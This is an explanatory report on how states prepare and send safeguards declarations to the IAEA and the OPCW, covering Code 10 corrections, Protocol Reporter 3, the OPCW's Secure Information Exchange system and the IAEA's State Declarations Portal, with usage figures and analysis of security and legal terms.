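If the correction is wrong too, the next one refers to the most recent version. Cain and colleagues give the example of a mistake in report 34, entry 61, which the state corrects in report 41, entry 14. A second correction, in report 52, entry 2, refers to report 41, entry 14, and the IAEA uses the latest version for its balance. The older versions become inactive but stay in the IAEA's system, so an analyst can see that a shipment of 150 kg was first reported as 105 kg, and when the state changed it.

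Additions work similarly. If report 118 has 82 entries and the state forgot one, the state includes the missing entry in a later report and assigns it to report 118 as entry 83.

In the Neptune example, report 181 contains the export of FUEL0114 as entry 16 and again, by mistake, as entry 17. To delete the duplicate, the state sends a new entry with an A in column 3, which makes a line inactive, and puts 181 and 17 in the correction columns. In the labelled format, the reference would be `309:D/NN;181/17#`, where D means deletion and NN is Neptune's country code. A state can also restore a deleted entry by correcting the deletion.

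The form that Cain and colleagues print for this deletion seems to contain a mistake. Its header names the area NN-B, but the duplicate is in NND3. Each area has its own sequence of report numbers, so a computer that processed the form as written would look for entry 17 in NN-B's report 181. If it found one, it would delete a valid entry and leave the duplicate in place.

A state cannot correct that kind of mistake through Code 10. The fixed format has no procedure for correcting a header, and in either case the correction procedure does not cover the area code, report number or entry number of an existing entry. The state has to write to the IAEA, whose staff change its record once the state agrees. The state and the plant must then make the same change in their own records, or the next correction may refer to an entry that the IAEA has recorded under another number.

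### Declaring sites and research under the Additional Protocol

Additional Protocol declarations contain few numbers that can be added up. They cover subjects such as nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, uranium mines, the manufacture of certain equipment, and plans for the next ten years. They must also describe every building on a nuclear site.

In its guidelines, the IAEA asks for a separate declaration for each relevant paragraph of the protocol's Article 2 and, under the paragraph on sites, for each site. A state with five sites would usually start with 12 declarations. Number 1 covers research, 2 to 6 the sites, and 7 to 12 the remaining subjects. Later declarations continue from number 13. Each declaration contains numbered entries. The first set of declarations usually describes the situation on a single date. An update covers a period, normally a calendar year, and describes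 the situation at the end of it.

Under the guidelines, a state can also link new information to an earlier entry. Suppose a state declared Building 12 at a site as a storeroom, in entry 5 of declaration 3, and the building has since become a laboratory. In the next update, the state describes the building again in full and writes "3–5" in the reference column. It doesn't have to mention the other buildings, because the IAEA assumes that any earlier entry left out of the update is still valid. If nothing at the site has changed, the state can write "No Change" for the whole declaration. If it has nothing to report under a paragraph, it writes "Nothing to Declare".

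This saves work, but a forgotten update looks the same as an unchanged building. If nobody tells the authority about the laboratory, the IAEA's files will still list Building 12 as a storeroom until an inspector visits or an analyst finds other evidence.

For many authorities, finding everything they should declare is a harder problem. Kovacic, Cain and colleagues (2017), in *Tools and Methodologies to Support Implementation of the IAEA's Additional Protocol*, describe a state that has always accounted for the fuel in its research reactor but may not know that a university laboratory is studying the nuclear fuel cycle or that a private company makes parts for nuclear plants. The authority has no existing reports from either, because neither necessarily handles nuclear material.

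Kovacic and colleagues recommend that authorities regularly search company websites, local news and scientific journals, then contact the organisations they find. A US program called the AP Declaration Helper takes the user through yes-or-no questions to decide whether an activity is likely to be declarable. Authorities should also record why they decided not to declare an activity, so that they can answer questions later and do not have to investigate it again the following year.

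### Protocol Reporter from version 1 to version 3

The IAEA released the first version of Protocol Reporter in 1999, two years after its Board of Governors approved the model Additional Protocol. Version 2 followed in December 2008. Both were desktop programs in which an authority could type in its entries and prepare a complete declaration.

*Protocol Reporter Update* (Rialhe, Therios and Idinger, 2014) reported that by 2014 version 2 no longer worked reliably on newer 64-bit operating systems. States and IAEA staff also wanted features it didn't have. The US Department of Energy offered to help in March 2013, and the IAEA accepted in May. Staff from both organizations met in Vienna three times between September 2013 and March 2014 to work out what the new program should do.

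Two Oak Ridge documents record the plans for version 3 of Protocol Reporter, or PR3. *Additional Protocol (AP) Protocol Reporter Version 3.0 (PR3) System Requirements Specification (SRS)* (Cain, Kovacic and colleagues, 2014) lists the functions. *Additional Protocol (AP) Protocol Reporter Version 3.0 (PR3) System Design Specification (SDS)* (Braden, Cain and colleagues, 2015) describes the design of the screens, data storage and checks. The requirements did not bind the IAEA, so the program it released in 2016 may differ from them in places.

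| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 1999 | December 2008 | 2016 |
| Type of program | Desktop | Desktop | Desktop, for one user at a time |
| Who prepares entries | The authority | The authority | The authority, or sites and companies in a separate mode |
| Older data it should import | None | Not specified in the Oak Ridge documents | Files from versions 1 and 2 |

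The separate modes were the biggest change for states with many sites. Braden and colleagues reasoned that the people who know what happens in a building usually know little about the Additional Protocol, and that officials familiar with the protocol have often never been inside. In PR3, the site manager can describe the building without learning how the whole declaration works. The authority then reviews the description and decides where it belongs in the declaration. A small state can have one official prepare the whole declaration.

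### Preparing a declaration in PR3

PR3 organizes information into entries, declarations and submissions. An entry describes one thing, such as Building 12. A declaration groups the entries for one paragraph of Article 2 and, where applicable, one site. A submission contains all the declarations that the state sends together, such as its annual update.

Under the 2014 requirements, the site manager can start from last year's entry. PR3 copies the description of Building 12 into a new entry and adds a reference to the old one. The manager then replaces "storeroom" with "laboratory". For Building 13, which has not changed, the manager can create a "No Change" entry. PR3 copies the old description and locks the fields that will go to the IAEA, so nobody can change them by accident. The manager can still edit internal comments.

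The manager saves the entries in a file and sends it to the authority. An official there adds the entries to the declaration for the site, then adds that declaration to the annual submission. PR3 numbers the declarations and entries in sequence and updates the references between them, so the official does not have to correct each reference by hand after removing a declaration and renumbering the rest.

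Some of the design is meant to prevent simple mistakes. A date such as 04/05 can mean 4 May or 5 April, depending on the country, so Braden and colleagues specified that PR3 should show the month as a word on screen. In the file for the IAEA, dates are written in the order year, month, day. Fields that stay inside the state have a different background colour, so that users are less likely to type a confidential remark into a field that is sent to the IAEA.

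PR3 checks an entry at the user's request and checks the whole submission again before creating the file for the IAEA. It warns of missing or inconsistent information, but under the requirements the official can proceed anyway. The OPCW's EDNA is stricter with some errors; for example, it does not save text in a number field. A more permissive program suits descriptions better. A site manager can save half an entry and finish it next week, and a state still waiting for one detail can meet its deadline and send the detail later. However, a state can also knowingly send an incomplete declaration.

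When the official exports the submission, PR3 leaves out internal comments and other data that the state does not have to declare. It also marks the submission as "prepared for submission" and makes it read-only, so the state's copy should match the file that the IAEA receives. The official can print the submission too.

PR3 needs no network connection, which helps a state that wants to keep draft declarations on an isolated computer. But it has no user accounts or passwords of its own, so anyone who can open the program can use all its functions. The contributor mode divides up the work but doesn't restrict what anyone can do. PR3 also doesn't control how files travel between a site and the authority. Cain and colleagues mention email and shared folders as possibilities in their 2014 requirements and leave the choice to the state. If a state sends its drafts by ordinary email, somebody could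 change an entry before the authority sees it.

The planned program also had to handle Additional Protocols that differ from the IAEA's model. China, France, India, Russia and the United Kingdom have such protocols, so Braden and colleagues gave each one its own checks. A template sets which fields PR3 shows and which rules it applies, and the IAEA can add a template without rewriting the rest of the program.

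### Site maps

A site declaration comes with a map. Rialhe and colleagues planned direct file attachments as one of the main improvements in PR3. The 2014 requirements let a user attach a file to an entry, a declaration or a whole submission, or type in the title of a document that the state is sending on paper.

An attached map may be only a scanned drawing. An analyst can find Building 12 on it and look up the matching entry, but a program cannot easily do this or check whether the drawing shows a building that the state left out of its entries.

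*Extending Protocol Reporter 3 into a universal AP reporting tool*, by Idinger, Keskinen and Shcherbinin, discusses a proposed format called the Digital Declaration Site Map. If the format gave each building an outline, a position and the same identifier as its entry in the list of buildings, a program could compare the map with that list, a satellite image and the previous year's map. The state would have to draw the map more carefully, and errors in the coordinates could create false discrepancies.

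### Fitting in Euratom

PR3 works most easily for a country where one authority collects all the entries and sends them to Vienna. Reporting is more complicated in the European Union, where Euratom, the nuclear safeguards body run by the European Commission, has its own inspectors and reporting rules. According to Idinger and colleagues, more than ten EU member states have used side letters to give the Commission responsibility for some of their Additional Protocol duties. Other member states declare those parts to the IAEA themselves.

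The same type of entry may therefore follow different routes in neighbouring countries. Cain and colleagues included extra data fields for Euratom in the 2014 requirements, but fields alone do not determine who reviews an entry, who may change it and who sends it. Idinger and colleagues considered it necessary to analyse these workflows in detail before adapting PR3.

The IAEA's guidelines number declarations in a single sequence for each state or other party. If a national authority and the Commission both sent a declaration 28 for the same country, a later reference to "28–3" could mean either one. The two bodies could avoid this by dividing up the numbers in advance or by letting one of them assign all the numbers, but the program has to support whichever arrangement they choose.

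A recital in the European Union's 2025 regulation on Euratom safeguards favours submitting reports and declarations electronically to make safeguards more efficient.

### States can choose another format

States do not have to use PR3 or follow the IAEA's guidelines for the Additional Protocol. Only the protocol is legally binding. A state could describe its sites in a letter, as long as the letter contained the information the protocol requires. Under Euratom's earlier rules, companies and member states had more incentive to follow the guidelines in the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation 2006/40/Euratom* (2005), because those that did could count on complying on the points the guidelines covered.

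Nearly all the states that had submitted Additional Protocol declarations before 2004 had followed the IAEA's guidelines, which spare a state from designing its own forms. PR3 is free, and states can request a copy by email (IAEA, *Software tools*) or through the State Declarations Portal (IAEA, *Forms and Templates*). The state, not the IAEA, remains responsible for making sure that a declaration prepared with the program is correct and complete.

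When a state sends a declaration on paper or in an unusual format, IAEA staff have to turn it into data before they can search it or compare it with the previous year's. Braden and colleagues expected that the IAEA might itself use PR3 for this, with its staff typing in the paper declarations.

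## How the OPCW's Secure Information Exchange System carries a file

After EDNA or EDIS produces the files for a chemical declaration, the national authority has to get them to The Hague. Until July 2014, the only authorised way to send classified information to the OPCW was by hand. Governments usually sent the papers or CD in the diplomatic pouch, a sealed bag for official documents going to their missions abroad. A member of the state's delegation then carried them to the Secretariat.

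### Late declarations and the diplomatic pouch

The Secretariat asks states that file late to fill in a questionnaire, and the OPCW's *Secure Information Exchange (SIX)* (2014) lists delivery difficulties among the most common reasons they gave. Preparing the declaration electronically did not help, because a CD travelled in the same pouch as paper. Amendments and answers to the Secretariat's questions had to go the same way. Some states occasionally sent the Secretariat confidential information by ordinary post or plain email instead.

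The project to replace the pouch began in 2012. *The Secure Information Exchange (SIX) Project at the OPCW* (Gulay and Milenkovic, 2014) describes how a team of declarations staff, lawyers and security specialists ran a successful pilot in 2013. Several states set up the software, exchanged keys with the Secretariat and sent it test documents. *Report by Mr Aladdin Alhmedawi Facilitator of the Secure Information Exchange System* (Alhmedawi, 2014) adds that the system underwent security audits before the OPCW announced it to its members.

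It is hard to tell how many declarations were late because of the pouch, since many late states give no explanation and a slow courier is less embarrassing to report than a failure to identify the country's chemical plants. The OPCW has recorded five reasons for lateness: a state may lack the necessary law, may not know which activities to declare, or may have trouble collecting the data, preparing the declaration or delivering it. In one round after the launch of SIX, four states explained their lateness and all blamed delivery, while seven others gave no explanation. According to the OPCW, 18 states were late with at least part of their declarations for 2017. Five of them explained why, and three of those blamed delivery.

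### Registering and exchanging keys

A state that wants to use SIX fills in a registration form. Under the terms the OPCW issued in May 2025, the state lists up to four people on the form, including a primary contact, and gives each person's job title, telephone number and email address. The OPCW advises against free webmail addresses. By signing the form, the head of the national authority accepts the terms on the state's behalf.

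Each person also needs a key pair. The state generates the keys itself, following the OPCW's guidelines and minimum security requirements, so the private key never has to leave the country. The public key goes to the Secretariat with the form, which includes the key's fingerprint. The Secretariat can check the key it received against that fingerprint.

In the other direction, the state downloads the Secretariat's public key from Catalyst, the OPCW's web portal for its members, and imports it into its own software. The terms make both sides responsible for checking that the keys are genuine at the start and at every renewal.

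Keys expire, so users have to renew them. The first renewal came at the end of 2015, about a year and a half after the launch, when the OPCW had all users update keys that were close to expiring. If a user lets a key lapse, the Secretariat sends that person nothing through SIX until it receives a new public key. A state must tell the Secretariat in writing as soon as possible if it loses a private key or suspects that someone has stolen it. It must also report when an official changes jobs, because that person could otherwise go on reading what the OPCW sends.

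### Sending the declaration

Suppose the official with the thiodiglycol declaration is ready to file on 30 March 2026, a day before the deadline. She first signs the files with her own private key and encrypts them with the Secretariat's public key. The OPCW requires both steps for everything sent through SIX except an updated public key, so they apply even to an unclassified letter.

The OPCW's *Catalyst* page describes SIX as encrypted end to end. This means that the official's software encrypts the file before it reaches the website, so someone who broke into the server would find the figure of 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol only in encrypted form.

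She then logs in to the SIX portal. At first users had to pass through a separate remote-access page, which the OPCW removed between late 2017 and mid-2018. A web application firewall now inspects the traffic and blocks anything it identifies as malicious. In the same period the OPCW added a second login factor, so users need a software token as well as a password and PIN. In February 2021 the OPCW sent new tokens to all users to bring everyone to the same standard. The current registration form lets users choose email, iPhone or Android for receiving the token.

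After logging in, the official uploads the encrypted files and writes a short accompanying message. SIX does not encrypt the message, so if she writes "Corrected production at EX-017: 42 tonnes, not 40", the plant's output is readable even though the file containing it is encrypted. The terms therefore tell users to keep classified information out of the message.

Four notices follow.

| Notice | Who gets it | What it confirms |
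|---|---|---|
| Automatic message on screen | The official | The upload succeeded |
| Automatic email | The Secretariat | A file is ready to download |
| Automatic email | The official | The Secretariat has downloaded the file |
| Email that a staff member writes | The official, with a copy to the state's permanent representative | The Secretariat has decrypted the file |

The staff member's email confirms that someone has opened the file, which the automatic upload and download notices do not. If the official had encrypted the declaration with an old public key of the Secretariat, the upload and download could both succeed, triggering both notices, and the Secretariat could still be unable to open the file. The 2014 terms referred more vaguely to successful "processing".

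Even that email doesn't show whether the contents are correct, because last year's declaration, attached by mistake, would also decrypt. A state that sends an incomplete or incorrect file must send an amendment or the whole file again, and explain how the new version relates to the old one. It can also recall a file it sent by mistake, but must tell the Secretariat why. The Secretariat can recall its own files too. A recall works best before the recipient downloads the file, because after that they may already have read it.

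No paper copy has to follow the electronic file. A letter that needs a signature can be sent as a scan of the signed page. This could save the Secretariat some of the work of comparing electronic declarations with "authoritative" paper copies, although the terms still allow for a signed original where there is an operational need for one.

### Who is responsible for the file

Until the upload succeeds, the state is responsible for protecting the declaration. It has to secure the official's computer, private key and password, and make sure she encrypts the file before uploading it.

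When a state sends a file to the Secretariat, the Secretariat is responsible for it once the upload succeeds. This covers the time the encrypted file waits on the server and continues after staff have downloaded and decrypted it. When the Secretariat sends a file to a state, it is responsible for the file in transit until the user's first successful download. The receiving state is then responsible for the document and must handle it according to its classification and the state's own national rules.

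Users must report possible security incidents to the OPCW's Office of Confidentiality and Security, which investigates and reports to those concerned. SIX records everything users do, and by logging in they agree that the OPCW may use these records in an investigation or dispute. The Secretariat can suspend an account if it notices suspicious activity.

The party responsible for protecting a file may not have to pay if it leaks. Under the 2025 terms, either side "may be held liable" for an unauthorised disclosure. But a later clause, absent from the 2014 terms, rules out any OPCW liability to a state for loss or damage from the use of SIX, whatever the reason. If an intruder obtained a plant's customer list from the Secretariat's side of the system and a competitor then took the customers, the state could rely on the first clause and the OPCW on the second. Disputes over breaches of confidentiality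 go through the OPCW's confidentiality procedure, and other disputes can ultimately go to a single arbitrator in The Hague.

In both versions the user must also protect the OPCW against third-party claims that arise from the user's acts. The Secretariat provides SIX as a "courtesy" and can change or withdraw it at any time. These terms would be normal for a free file-transfer website but are rather one-sided for a system that states use to meet a treaty obligation, though any state that dislikes them can deliver by hand instead.

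### What changed in May 2025

The OPCW rewrote the terms after online discussions with member states. It wanted to simplify registration, admit more users and send a wider range of documents through SIX. The table shows the main changes.

| | 2014 terms | May 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised users per state | Two | Four |
| How forms and public keys reach the OPCW | Diplomatic channel | Email or diplomatic channel |
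| Classified documents from the OPCW | The state ticks the levels it will accept | All levels, up to OPCW Highly Protected |
| When a state's declaration counts as received | At upload, provided that the Secretariat then downloads it | At the "first successful transmission" |
| When a document from the OPCW counts as received | At the user's first download | At the "first successful transmission" |
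| If a fault in SIX makes a state miss a deadline | The state is not in breach | No such protection |
| Designated laboratories | Not included | Two users each |

If a state has only two users, one holiday and one illness in late March could leave nobody able to send the declaration. Having four users makes that less likely, but there are then four private keys and four tokens to look after, and the authority has to remember to report when any of the four leaves. So far states have hardly used the extra places. In April 2025, just before the extra places became available, 67 states had 124 active users. A year later 69 states had 137, an average of just under two per state.

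Under the old terms, replacing an expired key meant going through the diplomatic channel again, and the user received nothing from the OPCW in the meantime. Sending keys by email cuts the wait to a day or less. Email also helps when an authority needs to remove a former employee, because that form had to go through diplomats too.

Using email weakens the fingerprint check. If the key and the form with its fingerprint arrive in the same email, a match shows only that the two belong together. Somebody in control of the official's mailbox could send a new key with a matching fingerprint. The diplomatic channel also carried both together, but an embassy is harder to impersonate than an email account. The Secretariat can restore most of the lost assurance by calling a number it already has, and a state that wants to be careful can still use the diplomatic channel.

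The 2014 form had a box for each classification level, so a state could accept routine letters through SIX and insist on paper for anything classified as OPCW Highly Protected. If a state ticked no boxes, the Secretariat sent it only unclassified documents until the matter was clarified. This cautious approach forced the Secretariat to keep track of each state's choices. Now a state that registers accepts documents of every classification level through SIX.

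The old arrangement was awkward for letters about trade. When one state's declared exports don't match another's declared imports, the Secretariat writes to both about the "transfer discrepancy". Under the rules the OPCW set in 2017, such a letter could go through SIX only if both states had registered. If the thiodiglycol plant's government used SIX but the importing country did not, both letters went out on paper. If both had registered but ticked different levels, the higher one applied.

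Since 2025, registered states have been able to use SIX to receive information about states that have never registered, so the example above no longer requires paper. But a government that has not registered because it distrusts the system can no longer keep its data out entirely, because the Secretariat may send its hand-delivered declaration to other members through SIX.

**The time of receipt.** Suppose the official uploads the declaration at 23:50 on 31 March and the Secretariat downloads it the next morning. Under the 2014 terms, the declaration was on time, because the upload time counted as the time of receipt once the download had confirmed it. The new terms use the phrase "first successful transmission" without defining it. The declaration is probably on time under these terms too if the phrase means the upload, but it is a day late if a successful transmission includes the download.

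The new wording matters more for documents going to states. Previously, a state received a letter only when one of its users downloaded it, so an official could delay receipt indefinitely by never logging in. If transmission means upload, officials can no longer do this, but a state whose only user is away could count as having received a letter that nobody has seen.

**Failure of the system.** In 2014 the OPCW promised that neither a state nor the Secretariat would be in breach of its obligations if technical problems within SIX prevented delivery. The 2025 terms omit this protection. The change avoids arguments about whether the fault lay in SIX or in the state's own internet connection, and it removes a possible excuse for a state that would have been late anyway. However, a state that uploads in the final hour now has no written protection if the server is down. It can tell the Secretariat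 about its difficulties, as the Executive Council has asked states to do since 2007, and hope the Secretariat is understanding. It is safer to upload a few days early or keep somebody in The Hague ready to deliver a CD, but either precaution reduces the time SIX saves.

### Who uses it

States do not have to use SIX. A registered state may send its declaration through SIX and its next letter by hand, or leave the system entirely. Some states send all their declarations to the OPCW through SIX. The British national authority does so, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2023 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

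The figures below come from the OPCW for 2015 and from the later notes in the same series.

| Date | States registered | Active or authorised users | Annual declarations on past activities sent through SIX that year | Documents from states since 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | 28 | 47 | 15 | 111 |
| August 2016 | 36 | 60 | 31 | 217 |
| July 2017 | 44 | 73 | 33 | 407 |
| July 2018 | 56 | 97 | 46 | 703 |
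| July 2019 | 59 | 101 | 46 | 935 |
| July 2021 | 61 | 107 | 38 | 1,539 |
| 30 April 2025 | 67 | 124 | 40 | 2,338 |
| 21 April 2026 | 69 | 137 | 42 | 2,588 |

The OPCW's later notes give 28 declarations for 2016 instead of 31. The last two rows stop in April, so they omit a few late declarations, but these would not change the trend much. Registration has kept growing, while the number of annual declarations has not. Thirteen more states had registered in 2026 than in 2018, but slightly fewer declarations came through SIX. According to the OPCW, 41 of the 66 registered states used it for their annual declaration in the whole of 2024. Some of the other 25 may have had nothing to declare or registered mainly to receive documents.

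By 21 April 2026, 42 of the 72 declarations received for 2025 (58 percent) had come through SIX. At about the same point a year earlier, 40 of 77 had (52 percent). The share rose mostly because fewer declarations had arrived in total.

The Secretariat received 250 documents between the last two dates in the table, which are just under a year apart. That is about one every working day, or between three and four a year from each registered state. The pace has changed little since 2018. At this volume, writing each confirmation by hand takes OPCW staff very little time, even if many of the files arrive in the same week in March.

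Nearly all of the 250 new documents seem to have been classified. Unclassified documents made up 14.8 percent of the total in April 2025 (roughly 346) and 13.8 percent a year later (roughly 357). Only about a dozen of the new documents were therefore unclassified, perhaps because an unclassified paper does not need a secure channel.

### Did declarations become more punctual?

SIX let individual states send declarations closer to the deadline and still be on time. In 2015, the first spring with SIX, five of the 15 declarations sent through it arrived in the last two days before the deadline, which the OPCW considered impossible by pouch. In 2016 all but one of the SIX declarations were on time, and half of them arrived in the last two days. However, the states that signed up early may have been better organised, and might have filed on time through any channel.

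The overall numbers are less favorable. They count states that had something to declare and filed after the deadline but before the end of the year.

| Declaration for | Due in | Late states |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | March 2013 | 39 |
| 2013 | March 2014 | 22 |
| 2014 | March 2015 | 17 |
| 2018 | March 2019 | 8 |
| 2019 | March 2020 | 28 |
| 2021 | March 2022 | 15 |
| 2023 | March 2024 | 20 |

The largest fall, from 39 to 22, came before SIX opened in July 2014, so SIX cannot have caused it. Lateness kept falling as more states joined, to a low of eight, then jumped in the spring when the pandemic began. It has not returned to that low.

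The dates in the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) help explain why a faster channel can't prevent every late declaration. Of the 90 states that declared activities for 2024, 21 were late. Six of these missed the deadline by a week or less, three of them by a single day, and might have met it with quicker delivery. But eleven were more than 30 days late, and Kuwait's declaration arrived 364 days after it was due. Delivery by diplomatic pouch doesn't take that long, so those authorities more likely had trouble collecting the data or preparing the declaration, which SIX can't fix.

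### Documents from the OPCW to states and laboratories

At first the Secretariat used SIX mainly to send states the inspection reports they asked for and reconciliation letters, in which it checks its records with a state. In 2015 it also set up the system for exchanges between its headquarters and field missions.

The OPCW says that states have been able to use SIX since 2017 to settle transfer discrepancies through the Secretariat. A state sends its letter to the Secretariat, which passes it on to the trading partner. Users exchange keys only with the Secretariat, so the Secretariat presumably has to decrypt each letter and encrypt it again for the other state. Authorities therefore don't have to manage keys for dozens of others, but the two states have no private channel between them.

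The 2025 terms allowed more of this traffic on the system. According to the OPCW, the Secretariat used SIX that year to send transfer discrepancy letters to 44 states and redacted declarations to 35. Redacted declarations are the versions of members' declarations that other members may see, and they go out twice a year. Only two states received the annual Verification Implementation Report, the OPCW's account of its inspections and other checks, through SIX. The Secretariat plans to use SIX for the next edition too.

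The system also serves eleven designated laboratories, which the OPCW has accredited to analyse samples away from the inspection site. They follow the same procedure as states, with their own keys and tokens, but each may register only two people.

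## How the IAEA's State Declarations Portal works

States can send their Code 10 reports and Protocol Reporter files to the IAEA in Vienna through the State Declarations Portal (SDP), a website that the IAEA opened in May 2017. They can also use it for letters and for answers to the IAEA's questions. Murray, Mock and colleagues report in *How the State Declarations Portal Provides A Secure Communication Channel* that the IAEA received 23,682 official communications from its members in 2020, or about 95 every working day, not counting daily informal exchanges between officials.

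### From post and disks to one website

The first Additional Protocol declaration reached the IAEA by post in March 1998. Over the decades, states also sent declarations on microfilm, cassettes, ZIP disks, CD-ROMs and USB sticks. *21st Century State Declarations*, by Queirolo, Rialhe and Mandl, lists the routes in use before the portal. An authority could send an encrypted email or a fax, which the paper describes as hard to read. It could also post a disk or a paper copy, or have an inspector or one of its own representatives carry it to Vienna. Whatever the route, IAEA staff had to check or reformat each declaration before loading it into their database, and they acknowledged receipt on paper. There were also separate secure systems, such as the Safeguards Mailbox.

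According to Murray and colleagues, having so many routes made it hard for an official with an urgent letter to tell which was quickest or which would reach the right person, although the IAEA had tried to explain what each was for. Email gradually became the default because it was direct. But the IAEA had many addresses for different purposes, and when an official left and the mailbox was closed, knowledge of past correspondence could be lost.

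The portal came out of a larger project called MOSAIC (Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology). The IAEA launched MOSAIC in 2015 to replace its safeguards information system with a more modern and secure one (IAEA, 2017), and finished it in 2018. The portal let states submit information directly to the new system, whereas much of it had previously arrived on paper.

A state may take up to 60 days to report a change in its nuclear material, so uploading the report instead of sending it by courier shortens the wait by a few days at most. Uploading saves more time afterwards, when the IAEA sends comments on each declaration and the state may have to reply. If a letter takes five days each way and the IAEA asks two questions, one after the other, the post alone adds 20 days.

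### Registration and login

According to the IAEA's *State Declarations Portal (SDP)* page, people at the permanent missions accredited to the IAEA and people responsible for safeguards information in their own country can register. An applicant first needs an account with Nucleus, the IAEA's general login for its online services, and then emails the portal's contact point. Each user also gives the IAEA a public key, which the IAEA will use to encrypt its replies. Murray and colleagues do not describe how the IAEA confirms that a key belongs to the person who sent it. The OPCW has the user write the key's fingerprint on the registration form for SIX.

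Users reach the portal through an ordinary browser and need no special computer. This helped during the pandemic, when many officials worked from home and the post was unreliable. The browser connects over HTTPS, which encrypts traffic in both directions and lets the user check the site's certificate, a digital document that identifies the IAEA as the site's owner.

To log in, a user enters a PIN together with a one-time code. As of 2021, the code came from an RSA SecurID token, a small device that generates a new code every 60 seconds. Someone who has only the PIN or only the token cannot log in.

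It is unclear whether the IAEA has since changed this procedure. Nucleus accounts use a username and password, but the IAEA may require an account only for registration and still use the PIN and token to control access to the portal.

### Sending a report

Neptune, the fictitious state in the Code 10 example, listed the export of fuel assembly FUEL0114 twice in report 181. Suppose its next report for the same area, number 182, deletes the duplicate, and an official wants to send that report through the portal.

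On her own computer, she signs the file with her private key and then encrypts it with the IAEA's public key before uploading it. The portal rejects unencrypted files, so she cannot send a readable report by mistake. (Software can usually recognise an encrypted file from its format without being able to open it.) She attaches the encrypted file to a "submission" in the portal, adds a description and sends it.

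The file then passes from the public website through the IAEA's internal network to the secure network of the Department of Safeguards, the part of the IAEA that checks declarations. Several servers store or forward the file along the way, and it stays encrypted on all of them. The IAEA decrypts the file with its private key only inside the secure network, then checks the signature with the official's public key.

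The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) refers to a "secure airgapped network", meaning one with no direct connection to outside networks. Staff presumably decrypt the files there. If so, an intruder who took over the public website would not yet have access to the readable reports or the private key used to decrypt them.

Because every file must be encrypted, the IAEA also does not have to sort files by sensitivity. States decide how sensitive their own information is, and they do not all use the same labels. If the portal accepted unclassified files unencrypted, an official who mislabeled a confidential file could expose it. Encrypting everything removes that risk, though it adds a little work for letters that are not sensitive.

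Encryption protects a file against unauthorised readers, but the signature provides most of the protection against tampering, because every user of the portal has the IAEA's public key and could encrypt a false report with it. Murray and colleagues credit encryption with both kinds of protection.

Because the file is decrypted so late, the website cannot check its contents. If the official attaches report 181 again instead of 182, the upload succeeds. The IAEA can discover the mistake only after the file has reached the secure network and a person or program has compared it with earlier reports.

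When the IAEA replies, it combines one or more files into a "Report Package", signs the package with its private key and encrypts it for one, some or all of the state's users. For example, it could send a question about the deleted entry to everyone at Neptune's authority, and a more sensitive letter only to the authority's head. If the IAEA encrypts a package for only one official, her colleagues cannot open it, which can cause delay when she is on holiday.

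By mid-2021 the IAEA had received 3,551 submissions and sent 678 reports through the portal.

### What stays readable beside the file

Each submission consists of a file and its metadata. The file contains the safeguards information, such as an accounting report or a site description. The metadata are the state's name, the user's identity, the date and a short description. Murray and colleagues describe end-to-end encryption only for the files. HTTPS protects the metadata on the way to the website, but the portal must be able to read them to list and search past submissions.

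For Neptune's report, the difference would probably look like this.

| Place | Can someone there read the file? | Can someone there read the metadata? |
|---|---|---|
| The official's computer | Yes, before she encrypts it | Yes |
| The internet connection | No | No |
| The public website | No | Yes |
| The IAEA's internal network | No | Probably |
| The secure safeguards network | Yes, after decryption | Yes |

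As with the accompanying message in SIX, the official has to keep sensitive details out of the description. "Accounting report, October" would be enough for the IAEA to know what had arrived.

Even if a submission's description reveals little, its metadata still shows the date and the sender. States send accounting reports on a monthly cycle and Additional Protocol updates around 15 May, but a state that may have lost nuclear material must send a special report without delay, whatever the date. Someone who could see only the metadata might therefore notice a submission at an unusual time and guess that something had happened.

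The IAEA could hide more by moving the description into the encrypted file, but users searching for an old letter would then see less on the website. Readable details also help direct mail to the right people, because a program can route a submission before decryption only if it can read something about it. In its 2025 report to the General Conference, the IAEA listed more flexible routing of correspondence arriving through the portal among the year's main IT improvements.

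### Letting plants take part

Facility operators can also use the portal in what Murray and colleagues call a "siloed manner", with each operator's work kept separate. If Neptune has a fuel factory and a power station under different owners, the factory's staff could use the portal without seeing the power station's correspondence.

This could replace some of the emails and shared folders that plants use to send drafts to their authority. It also lets fewer people see commercially sensitive figures, because a competitor with an account on the same portal can access only its own compartment.

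If the factory encrypts a draft report with only the IAEA's public key, Neptune's authority cannot read or review it. For the authority to approve the report, the factory must also encrypt it with the authority's key or send the authority a readable copy through another channel.

The portal's compartments rely on access rights, so they work only as well as the authority manages those rights. When an engineer moves from a factory to a power station, someone has to remove her access to the factory's compartment before giving her access to the power station's.

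### A shared record of correspondence

The portal keeps a record of everything that passes between a state and the Department of Safeguards. Active users can search and filter this record and attach informal comments to a communication. If the IAEA asks about the duplicate entry, Neptune's official could reply with a comment instead of a formal letter, saying that she is waiting for the plant's shipping papers and will send a correction next week.

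Suppose she retires two years later and an inspector asks her successor why report 181 has one fewer export than before. The successor can look up report 182 in the portal and see the comment about the shipping papers. If she had explained the change by email, the answer might be in a mailbox that the authority closed when she left.

The record also helps settle disagreements about dates. If the state believes it sent a correction in October and the IAEA believes it came in November, both can check the same entry instead of comparing the dates a letter was sent and received.

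However, the encryption limits what a new official can read. Her predecessor encrypted the outgoing files with the IAEA's public key, so only the IAEA can open those copies unless the software added another key. The IAEA encrypted its replies for the predecessor, whose private key the new official should not have. She may therefore be able to see that an exchange took place and read the comments, but not open the files. Authorities can avoid this by keeping their own decrypted copies in a secure archive, which they would need anyway because the next report or correction has to build on the last.

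### Who uses it

Using the portal is voluntary. Turkey was the first state to use it for both accounting reports and Additional Protocol declarations, according to Mermer and Can of the Turkish Atomic Energy Authority in *State Declarations Portal and Protocol Reporter 3 experiences of Turkey*. The authority had also tried Protocol Reporter 3 from the start and had some problems with it.

By mid-2021, 94 states were using the portal, about half of the 191 that had safeguards agreements four years later. They had 284 active users, or about three per state. Each state had sent an average of 38 submissions since the launch, though a country with dozens of nuclear plants would have sent far more than one with a single research reactor.

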